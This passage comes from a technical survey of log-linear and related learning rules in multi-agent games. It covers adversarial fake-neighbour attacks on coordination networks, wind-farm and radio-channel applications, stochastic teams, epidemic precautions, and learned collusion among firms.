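Log-linear learning works better with a fixed agent if a designer has made the potential equal to welfare. Fixing one agent's action doesn't change the potential of the remaining joint actions, so the Gibbs formula still applies to the other agents. Given the fixed action, they maximize total welfare, which includes the fixed agent's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with common payoffs, if agent 1 is fixed at A, agent 2 plays A because it gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0.8.

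An adversary can do more damage by corrupting the payoffs that agents compare. Borowski and Marden (2015) studied an adversary that poses as a friendly agent on a network in *Understanding the influence of adversaries in distributed systems*. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) extended this work in *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems*. In their game, two linked agents each get 1 + α if both play A, 1 if both play B and 0 if they differ. An agent's payoff is the total over its links. The potential is half of welfare, so log-linear learning normally leads everyone to play A. The adversary can attach at most one fake neighbour to each agent, and the fake neighbours always play B.

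Suppose n agents form a ring and k of them have a fake neighbour. The potential is n(1 + α) when all play A and n + k when all play B. The adversary can therefore make everyone play B if α is below k/n and it spreads the fake neighbours evenly. In a ring of 100 agents with α = 0.25, 26 evenly spaced fake neighbours are enough. If the adversary attaches them to 26 agents in a row, only those 26 play B.

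Denser networks are harder to attack, because agents have more real neighbours to offset each fake one. In any network, k fixed fake neighbours can make everyone play B only if the advantage α is at most k divided by the number of links. If all 100 agents are linked to each other, there are 4,950 links, so even 99 fake neighbours can overcome an advantage of at most 0.02.

The adversary can also move its fake neighbours between rounds. Brown and colleagues find these limits for a ring:

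| Fake neighbours | Everyone plays B if α is below |
|---|---|
| k, in fixed places | k/n |
| k, moved at random every round (k < n) | 1/2 |
| 1, placed in response to current play | 1/2 |
| 2, placed in response to current play | 2/3 |
| 3 to n − 1, placed in response to current play | (n − 1)/n |

One randomly moving fake neighbour can do as much as 50. The first agent to switch from A to B loses 2(1 + α) from its real neighbours but may gain 1 from a fake one, so the resistance is 1 + 2α. The first agent to switch from B to A loses 2 from its real neighbours and may have no fake neighbour at that moment, so the resistance is 2. After the first switch in either direction, the others can follow without resistance. The agents therefore favour B if 1 + 2α is less than 2, and k affects only the constant factors.

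Those factors can be enormous. For B to spread around a ring of 100 agents, a single fake neighbour has to turn up next to the right agent repeatedly, by chance. By a rough calculation, at α = 0.25, β would have to exceed about 900 before the agents spent more time all playing B than all playing A. The first switch alone would then have a probability of around e^(−1350), so nobody could wait long enough to see B spread. An adversary that reacts to current play is a more realistic threat. In simulations by Brown and colleagues with ten agents and β = 2, this type brought everyone to B at least ten times faster than the other types when it had few fake neighbours and α was large.

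An adversary can sometimes lower welfare more by splitting the network between A and B than by making everyone play B. *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (Paarporn, Canty and colleagues, 2019) studies an adversary that uses fake neighbours of both kinds to minimize welfare. If it knows the network, it can divide a ring into alternating stretches of A and B, so that the links between stretches yield nothing. When α = 0.25, it needs five fake neighbours to hold a stretch of nine agents at B. Eight links yield 1 each when all nine play B, but ten would yield 1.25 each if they all switched to A, so the fake neighbours have to make up the difference of 4.5.

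At α = 0.5, this method can reduce welfare to 52% of the maximum, compared with 67% when everyone plays B. An adversary with fixed fake neighbours needs to influence six in seven agents to reduce welfare this far, while one that reacts to current play needs to influence only two in seven.

A designer can defend against fake neighbours by making agents overvalue A, but this makes them respond badly to agents that really are fixed. Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden (2019), in *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games*, calculated the worst-case losses across all connected networks. Suppose the true advantage of A is 0.25. If the agents use this value, fixed agents cause no loss relative to the best outcome possible given their actions, but an adversary that gives every agent a fake neighbour can destroy up to 60% of welfare. If the agents instead act as if the advantage were slightly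 above 1.5, fake neighbours do no harm, but fixed agents can cause a loss of about 50%. Choosing between the two values by a coin toss reduces the worst expected losses to 30% from fake neighbours and 25% from fixed agents. A single value that kept the worst-case loss from fixed agents at about 25% would allow a loss of at least 40% from fake neighbours.

An agent that does not follow the rule can also improve the outcome. In the coordination game with payoffs of 4 and 5, log-linear learning normally favours (A, A), the worse equilibrium. If agent 1 always plays B, agent 2 gets 5 from B and 3 from A, so agent 2 mostly plays B too, and the two are mostly at (B, B), the better equilibrium.

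In a large population, changing a few agents may not be enough to change the long-run outcome. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) studies agents who have the same payoffs but different attitudes to risk. They usually play a best reply but occasionally make mistakes. In one example, the 30% who seek risk play A and the 70% who avoid it play B. This is an equilibrium with an average payoff of 1.97, although everyone would get 4 if all played A. A planner can make A the long-run outcome by making some agents more risk-seeking, but has to change a minimum share of the population, however strongly each agent is changed.

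## Where have these rules been applied, and what did they achieve?

Marden and colleagues suggested using the welfare-maximizing rule to route information through networks, as well as to control wind farms. Researchers have since adapted noisy learning rules to radio channels, to games whose state changes over time, and to markets. Most of the evidence consists of proofs and small simulations.

### Wind farms

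Marden, Ruben and Pao (2013), in *A Model-Free Approach to Wind Farm Control Using Game Theoretic Methods*, prove that a completely decentralized learning rule maximizes a wind farm's energy production without a model of how the turbines affect each other. The guarantee for the welfare-maximizing rule requires interdependence, which a single row of turbines lacks, so their description of the rule as efficient in virtually any distributed system is too broad.

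One way around this is to give every turbine the whole farm's power as its payoff. Deljouyi does this by treating the problem as a game in which all turbines have identical interests. A turbine that changes the farm's total power then changes everyone's payoff, even if it stands at the end of the row. Safe experimentation dynamics, another method proposed for wind farms, also uses total power. The turbines make random changes to their settings and keep them if the total rises. But somebody has to measure the total and send it to every turbine.

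Convergence time is a harder problem. Bitar and Seiler (2013) point out that performance may suffer if the wind changes faster than the rule converges, and a rough calculation suggests that the wind usually would. If turbines stand 600 metres apart in a wind of 10 metres per second, a change in one turbine's wake takes about a minute to reach the next turbine, so each round must last at least a minute. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3/4 and 4/5, two agents using the welfare-maximizing rule at ε = 0.001 stay in a settled state for about 500,000 rounds, which is almost a year with one-minute rounds. At ε = 0.1 they stay for less than an hour, but they then spend only 37% of their time settled at the best joint action.

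Other methods that need no model of the farm can be much faster. *Distributed Model-Free Turbine Repositioning for Wake Overlap Minimization* (2026) simulates floating turbines that turn to reposition themselves and reduce wake overlap. The model-free controller raised total power to 8.499 megawatts, 49.3% more than the 5.693 megawatts produced when each turbine ran only its baseline controller. A controller that used a simplified model of the farm reached 8.488 megawatts. The model-free controller took about 1,000 seconds to settle, longer than the model-based one. That is enough time for only about 16 one-minute rounds, so the result supports distributed model-free control in general but not the welfare-maximizing rule.

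Two tests on physical turbines also used other methods. *Axial induction controller field test at Sedini wind farm* (2020) covers a row of nine turbines in Sardinia. The engineers adjusted the same setting as in the wind-farm example, but they calculated its values in advance from a wake model that fitted the site's historical data well. This weakens one argument for payoff-based rules, that engineers have no usable model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) tested a different kind of learning in a wind tunnel with changing wind directions. It criticizes several model-free optimizers for treating a farm as a fixed map from settings to power. That criticism also applies to the welfare-maximizing rule, which assumes that payoffs depend only on the current joint action.

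### Sharing radio channels

Radio devices can play many more rounds per day than turbines. Bistritz and Leshem (2018), in *Game of Thrones*, study users who each pick a channel in every round. If two users pick the same channel, both get nothing. Otherwise, a user gets a random reward whose average depends on both the user and the channel, because a channel that is clear in one place may be poor in another. Users see only their own choices and rewards, and don't know how many others there are. In the following example with two users, the numbers are average rewards:

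| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| User 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both users prefer channel A, but the best assignment gives A to user 2 and B to user 1, for a total of 1.6. The opposite assignment totals 1.2.

The Game of Thrones algorithm divides time into epochs, and each epoch has three phases. In epoch k, with constants c₁, c₂, c₃ and s chosen by the designer:

1. **Exploration**, for c₁kˢ rounds. Users pick channels at random and average the rewards they get from each one. A reward of exactly zero means a collision, so they leave it out.
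2. **Coordination**, for c₂kˢ rounds. Users follow a variant of the welfare-maximizing rule, with their estimated averages as payoffs.
3. **Exploitation**, for c₃2ᵏ rounds. Each user sticks to the channel it most often played while content, counting roughly the last half of all coordination phases.

The first phase deals with the noise in the rewards. During coordination, users check only whether each reward is zero, so random variation in its size can't make a content user discontent. The best assignment stays the same as long as each estimate is off by less than 1/(2n) of the gap between the best and second-best totals, which is 0.1 in the example.

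The game isn't interdependent, because if users 1 and 2 collide on one channel while user 3 is on another, nothing user 3 does can change their payoffs of zero. Under the original rule, the two could become content with zero, and user 3 could never disturb them. Bistritz and Leshem therefore don't let a user become content after a collision. Every content user is then alone on its channel, and a discontent user can always disturb it by picking that channel.

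They also change the acceptance probability to

(u / u_max) · ε^(u_max − u),

where u_max is the user's estimated reward on its favourite channel. A user always accepts its favourite, so the total resistance to accepting an assignment is only what the users lose compared with everyone getting their favourite. The constant c, which makes experiments rare, has to exceed this loss at the best assignment. In the example the loss is 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1, whereas the original rule requires c to be at least 2. With c = 1 and ε = 0.001, the users spend 94% of the coordination rounds settled at the best assignment and leave it about once in 500 rounds. With c = 2, the share would be only slightly higher, at 96%, but they would leave about once in 500,000 rounds, so they could be stuck at the wrong assignment for just as long.

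If ε is small enough, the users play the best assignment in more than half of the coordination rounds in the long run. The channel each user plays most often is then its channel in the best assignment, so the users agree without exchanging messages. The best assignment is unique with probability one because the rewards are continuous.

Bistritz and Leshem prove that the expected regret, the reward lost compared with using the best assignment from the start, grows at most in proportion to (log T)^(1+s) over T rounds. This is close to the best possible, since no method can achieve growth slower than log T. The bound holds because exploitation soon takes up nearly all the rounds. With s = 0.1 and the other three constants set to 1,000, the first ten epochs contain about 23,000 rounds of exploration and coordination and about two million rounds of exploitation.

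But the bound applies only when T is large enough. Until the first two phases are long enough to be reliable, the users may spend whole exploitation phases on a wrong assignment, and these phases keep doubling in length. If the users only became reliable in epoch 20, about a billion rounds would already have passed. A smaller ε makes the best assignment more dominant but also slows coordination, so the users can take even longer to become reliable.

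### Games whose state changes over time

In the games so far, a joint action affects only the current payoffs. In a stochastic game, it also affects which state the agents face next. For example, machines that share a battery may get higher payoffs now by draining it, but lower payoffs later. Each agent therefore has to weigh its current payoff against future ones, which it discounts by a factor γ per round.

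Sayin, Unlu and Donmez have extended log-linear learning to stochastic teams, in which all agents receive the same payoff r. The idea is to treat each state s as a separate game with the payoffs

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of the next state.

When the agents visit a state, one of them revises its action by the log-linear formula, using Q as its payoff. The others repeat what they last did in that state. If Q were fixed, this would be ordinary log-linear learning with common payoffs, and the agents would mostly play the joint action with the highest Q. But Q depends on the value of the next state, which keeps changing as the agents learn how to play there.

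Sayin and Unlu (2022), in *Logit-Q Learning in Markov Games*, solve this by letting the agents play in blocks of rounds. Q stays fixed within a block, and the agents update it at the end. They can estimate a state's value in two ways:

- **Average payoff.** Agents average Q over everything they played in the state. Since this includes their mistakes, the estimate can stay too low by up to ln N / (β(1 − γ)), where N is the number of joint actions.
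- **Most frequent joint action.** Agents use only the Q of the joint action they played most often. This estimate converges to the true optimum.

Both results hold with probability one if the blocks become longer without limit.

The simulations used five agents with five actions each, five states, β = 1,000, γ = 0.6 and payoffs of at most 1. The value estimates approached the optimum in 20 runs, both when the agents knew how states follow one another and when they had to learn it. In the second case, the agents first played at random for a million rounds, about 64 for each of the 15,625 combinations of state and joint action, and the later estimates were noisier. At β = 1,000, an agent makes a mistake that loses 0.02 only about once in 500 million revisions, and each run took only a few minutes on a laptop. The agents therefore can't have escaped from deep traps, so the simulations give little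 evidence about games that have them.

*Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) removes the blocks, which the agents would have to coordinate. Each agent instead adjusts Q after every round, as in Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent. It moves its estimate for the latest state and joint action a little towards the payoff it received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. These adjustments shrink over time, so Q eventually changes slowly enough for log-linear learning to keep up.

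The most-frequent version again has no error in the limit if one agent revises at a time. The averaging version's guarantee is much weaker. By the formulas in the proof, the discounted payoff of the agents' average play can fall short of the optimum by up to

(1 + γ) ln N / (β(1 − γ)²).

In the simulation, three agents had two actions each, with three states, β = 20 and γ = 0.6, which gives a bound of 1.04. The payoffs were scaled to keep Q between 0 and 1, so this bound allows any outcome. Still, after a million rounds, the averaging versions were close to the optimum in ten runs, and the most-frequent versions reached it. These results describe the play that agents infer from past frequencies, while their actual actions still include occasional mistakes because β stays fixed.

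Donmez and colleagues also cover some games in which the agents' payoffs differ. The payoffs in each state must form a potential game, and only one agent may influence which state comes next. The learned play then approximately maximizes that agent's discounted payoff, but it may not maximize welfare.

### When past play changes the payoffs

Agents' past actions can change the payoffs they face even when the agents don't plan for the future. If a rescue drone finds a victim, for example, other drones no longer gain anything by searching for that person. The joint action alone is then no longer a Markov chain, so the tree method doesn't apply directly.

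Collins, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments*, avoid this problem by comparing the changing game with a fixed one. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the fixed game has a potential function that reaches its maximum only when everyone plays 1. In the changing game, the payoff for action 1 must always be at least as high as in the fixed game, and the payoff for action 0 must be no higher. Both conditions must also hold when more of the other agents play 1 in the changing game than in the fixed game.

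The two games can be compared by running log-linear learning in both from the same start, with the same agent revising in each round and the same random numbers. If everyone who plays 1 in the fixed game also plays 1 in the changing game, the revising agent is at least as likely to choose 1 in the changing game. The shared random numbers then preserve this ordering in the next round. So at every point in time, the probability that all agents play 1 is at least as high in the changing game as in the fixed one. Any upper bound on how long the fixed game takes to reach that state therefore also holds for the changing game.

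One example is mask-wearing in an epidemic. A person who takes precautions earns q plus the infected share of the population for each neighbour who does the same. A person who takes none earns 1 for each neighbour who also takes none. Precautions reduce infections, which makes precautions less attractive. Let h be the recovery rate divided by the infection rate when everyone is careful, and suppose h is below 1, so the disease never dies out. The healthy share eventually stays at or below h, so at least 1 − h of the population remains infected. Everyone taking precautions is then stochastically stable if q + (1 − h) > 1, which simplifies to q > h.

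The paper gives the condition as q + h > 1, which appears to confuse the healthy share with the infected share. Suppose h = 0.8 and q = 0.3, which satisfies the paper's condition. If precautions hardly affect the spread, about 20% of people are infected whatever anyone does. Taking precautions then earns 0.5 per careful neighbour, while going without earns 1 per careless neighbour, so log-linear learning favours going without. With q = 0.9, precautions earn at least 1.1 and the argument works.

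*A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2022) extends the comparison to other rules in which one agent revises at a time, such as always playing a best reply. It also applies the comparison to firms deciding whether to share information about cyber threats when the value of that information changes over time. Both papers prove their results for games with two actions, and the method works only if the changing payoffs always push agents towards the same action.

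### Learned collusion

In all these applications, success means high payoffs for the learners, but Wang and Wu show how this can harm people outside the game. Their rule selects the approximate equilibria that give the least profitable firm the highest profit, because that firm is the most likely to upset an outcome by replacing a belief that passed its test. At a noise level of 0.1, a firm that values its prospects at 1 replaces such a belief 10% of the time, while a firm that values them at 2 does so 1% of the time.

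To see who gains and who loses, suppose two firms with no costs each choose a whole number of units to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Buyers' surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they actually pay.

| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
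| Collusion | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

Collusion raises the firms' combined profit from 32 to 36 and costs the buyers 14. Welfare therefore rises if it counts only the firms, although the market as a whole loses 10.

In a single round, collusion isn't stable, because a firm that produced 4 or 5 units would earn 20 instead of 18. It can be stable if the firms remember recent rounds. In the strategy used in the proof, both firms produce 3 until the signals suggest that somebody deviated, then punish the deviation by producing 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and then return to 3. In this market, each round of punishment costs a firm 2, as much as it gained by deviating, so two rounds are enough to deter a sufficiently patient firm if the signals are accurate.

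Producing 4 in every round is still an equilibrium. The firms collude because the learning process selects the best collusive equilibrium instead, which gives the least profitable firm more. No firm has to aim for high joint profits. Longer memory can't lower the profit that the least profitable firm expects under its own beliefs, because firms can always ignore the extra rounds. A firm can also shift the outcome in its favour by replacing its beliefs more readily than the others do, much as the selfish agent does by changing its acceptance probability under the welfare-maximizing rule.

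The result is a proof about one kind of learning with suitably chosen parameters. It requires the firms to know a model of the game, coordinate when they test their beliefs, and repeatedly restart play to collect data, so it doesn't show that ordinary pricing software will collude. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with memory length. If each firm in the example can produce 0 to 6 units, there are at least 2,401 possible histories with a two-round memory and at least 117,649 with a three-round memory.

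### How far the rules scale

| Application | Evidence | Agents and actions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio channels (Bistritz and Leshem) | Proof and simulation | Any number of users, at least as many channels | Regret bound holds once T is large enough |
| Stochastic teams (Sayin and Unlu) | Proof and simulation | Simulated: 5 agents, 5 actions, 5 states | Over a million rounds if agents must learn how states change |
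| Stochastic teams (Donmez and colleagues) | Proof and simulation | Simulated: 3 agents, 2 actions, 3 states | A million rounds |
| Epidemic precautions (Collins and colleagues) | Proof | Any number of agents, 2 actions | At most as long as the fixed game, once infections are high enough |
| Competing firms (Wang and Wu) | Proof | Any finite number of firms and outputs | Guarantee only in the long run |

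The proofs cover groups of any size, but the simulated teams are tiny. The smaller one has 24 combinations of state and joint action, so a million rounds averages more than 40,000 per combination.

Whether a million rounds is too many depends on how long a round takes. Radios that choose a channel every millisecond would need about 17 minutes, while turbines with one-minute rounds would need almost two years, during which the wind would change constantly.

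Memory also limits some of the methods. In logit-Q learning, every agent stores a value for each joint action in each state. With ten agents and five actions each, that is nearly ten million values per state, and the agents would have to play most of those joint actions repeatedly to learn them. In Game of Thrones, each user stores only one estimate and a few counts per channel, however many other users there are.
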